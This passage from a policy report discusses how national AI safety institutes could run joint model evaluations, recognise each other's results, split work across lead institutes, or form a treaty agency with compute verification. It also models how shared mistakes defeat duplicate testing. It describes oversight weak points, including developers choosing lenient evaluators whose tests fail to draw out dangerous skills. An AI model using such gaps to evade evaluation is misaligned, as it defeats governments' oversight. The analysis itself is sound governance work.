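Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Kenya's institute has a permanent team but no documented computing resources, so the secretariat might have to rent some for it. The United States could take part without giving up any authority, and NIST says it wants international evaluation to reflect "gold-standard measurement science". An institute might still refuse because it fears a poor published result, so the members could keep the first round anonymous to let each institute learn where it stood before the others did.

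#### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, one institute would test a model and the others would accept the score without repeating the test. Researchers already treat recognition as a sign of good governance in related fields. The country index *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts whether a country has signed international arrangements for recognising accreditation, and separately whether it has joined international AI evaluations. But accreditation confirms that a laboratory or certifier is competent, without committing another government to accept a particular model's score.

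Recognising each other's results would save developers and institutes much work, but developers that could choose their institute might pick the one with the weakest elicitation, because a model looks safer if the evaluator fails to bring out its dangerous skills. Securities regulators had a similar worry about companies that sought licences in lenient countries. The institutes could limit the problem by recognising an institute's results only for the kinds of tests in which it had done well in recent blind comparisons. Governments would also need to recognise only the score and judge the risk themselves.

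#### Lead institutes

Something like a lead institute for each risk is already emerging. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that governments increasingly test on their own and specialise in risks that match their priorities and security expertise. Belfield also discusses specialisation as the Network develops. Britain might lead on hacking, for example, and Singapore on failures in different languages.

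This would make good use of scarce experts, but the other institutes could lose the ability to check the lead's work. Adan and colleagues report that LLM judges in the third joint test were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice such failures had the least control over the scoring tools. This suggests that a lead institute should have to let others examine its tools and repeat some of its tests, though it does not prove that the division of work caused the failures.

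#### A treaty-based agency

Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency is the most ambitious design. It takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model and would grow out of the Network in five phases:

1. National institutes run their first evaluations of the most advanced models.
2. Governments develop the Network.
3. They agree on safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether countries comply.
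5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Countries without approved rules would lose access to the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join that the Network cannot offer. The plan depends on developers needing enormous computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms or more distributed training would weaken it. He also thinks building such institutions may take decades.

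Other proposals address how countries could trust one another to keep an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional safety treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that uses special hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides have checked. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss approaches based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and say the mechanisms vary in maturity.

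Verification of this kind could help confirm that a country had not trained a large model in secret, but it could not establish whether a declared model's true score on a hacking test was 48% or 60%. To measure that, the agency would need its own evaluators or reliable national ones. The agency could make judgements consistent only if governments also gave it a threshold to apply or the authority to choose one, and the United States currently seems unlikely to accept either.

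### One evaluator, one mistake

A mistake by a single central evaluator could mislead every government. If its software marked correct answers wrong, for example, they would all think the model weaker than it was. Duplicate tests can expose such faults, as they did with Singapore's maths score in the 2024 pilot.

Duplication helps more when the institutes make different mistakes. Suppose each misses a dangerous skill 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, two institutes both miss it 4% of the time. But if half of each institute's mistakes come from something they all share, such as the same software or badly designed tasks, they all miss the skill together in 10% of cases. In the other 90%, each misses it independently about 11% of the time, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. Two institutes would then both miss the skill in about 11% of all cases.

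The last column shows the other side of the trade-off, under the same assumption that each institute independently fails a safe model 5% of the time.

| Institutes | All miss the skill, independent mistakes | All miss the skill, half of mistakes shared | At least one fails a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 | Almost never | 10% | 40% |

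When institutes share mistakes, the second one brings nearly all of the benefit, and the other eight mostly add false alarms. A second evaluator with different tasks and software would help more than several that use the same ones as the first. The Network's members are not fully independent, since many use the same software and follow the same guidance.

Defenders of a central body can reply that it could get the same protection by paying two teams to test each model separately. This would catch many technical faults. But the teams would share managers and a budget, and any pressure on the body to clear an important company's model would affect both teams. An institute in another country is less likely to face the same pressure at the same time.

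The second evaluator doesn't have to repeat every task. In the earlier example of institutes A and B, a faulty connection lowered the score on 400 tasks by 12 points. If another institute repeated 100 of those tasks, 16 failures might become passes and, because models vary from run to run, 4 passes might become failures. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time, so the institute would probably discover the fault. With 25 tasks, the split might be 4 to 1, which chance would produce more than a third of the time. A partial repeat can therefore save three quarters of the work, but a much smaller one would be of little use.
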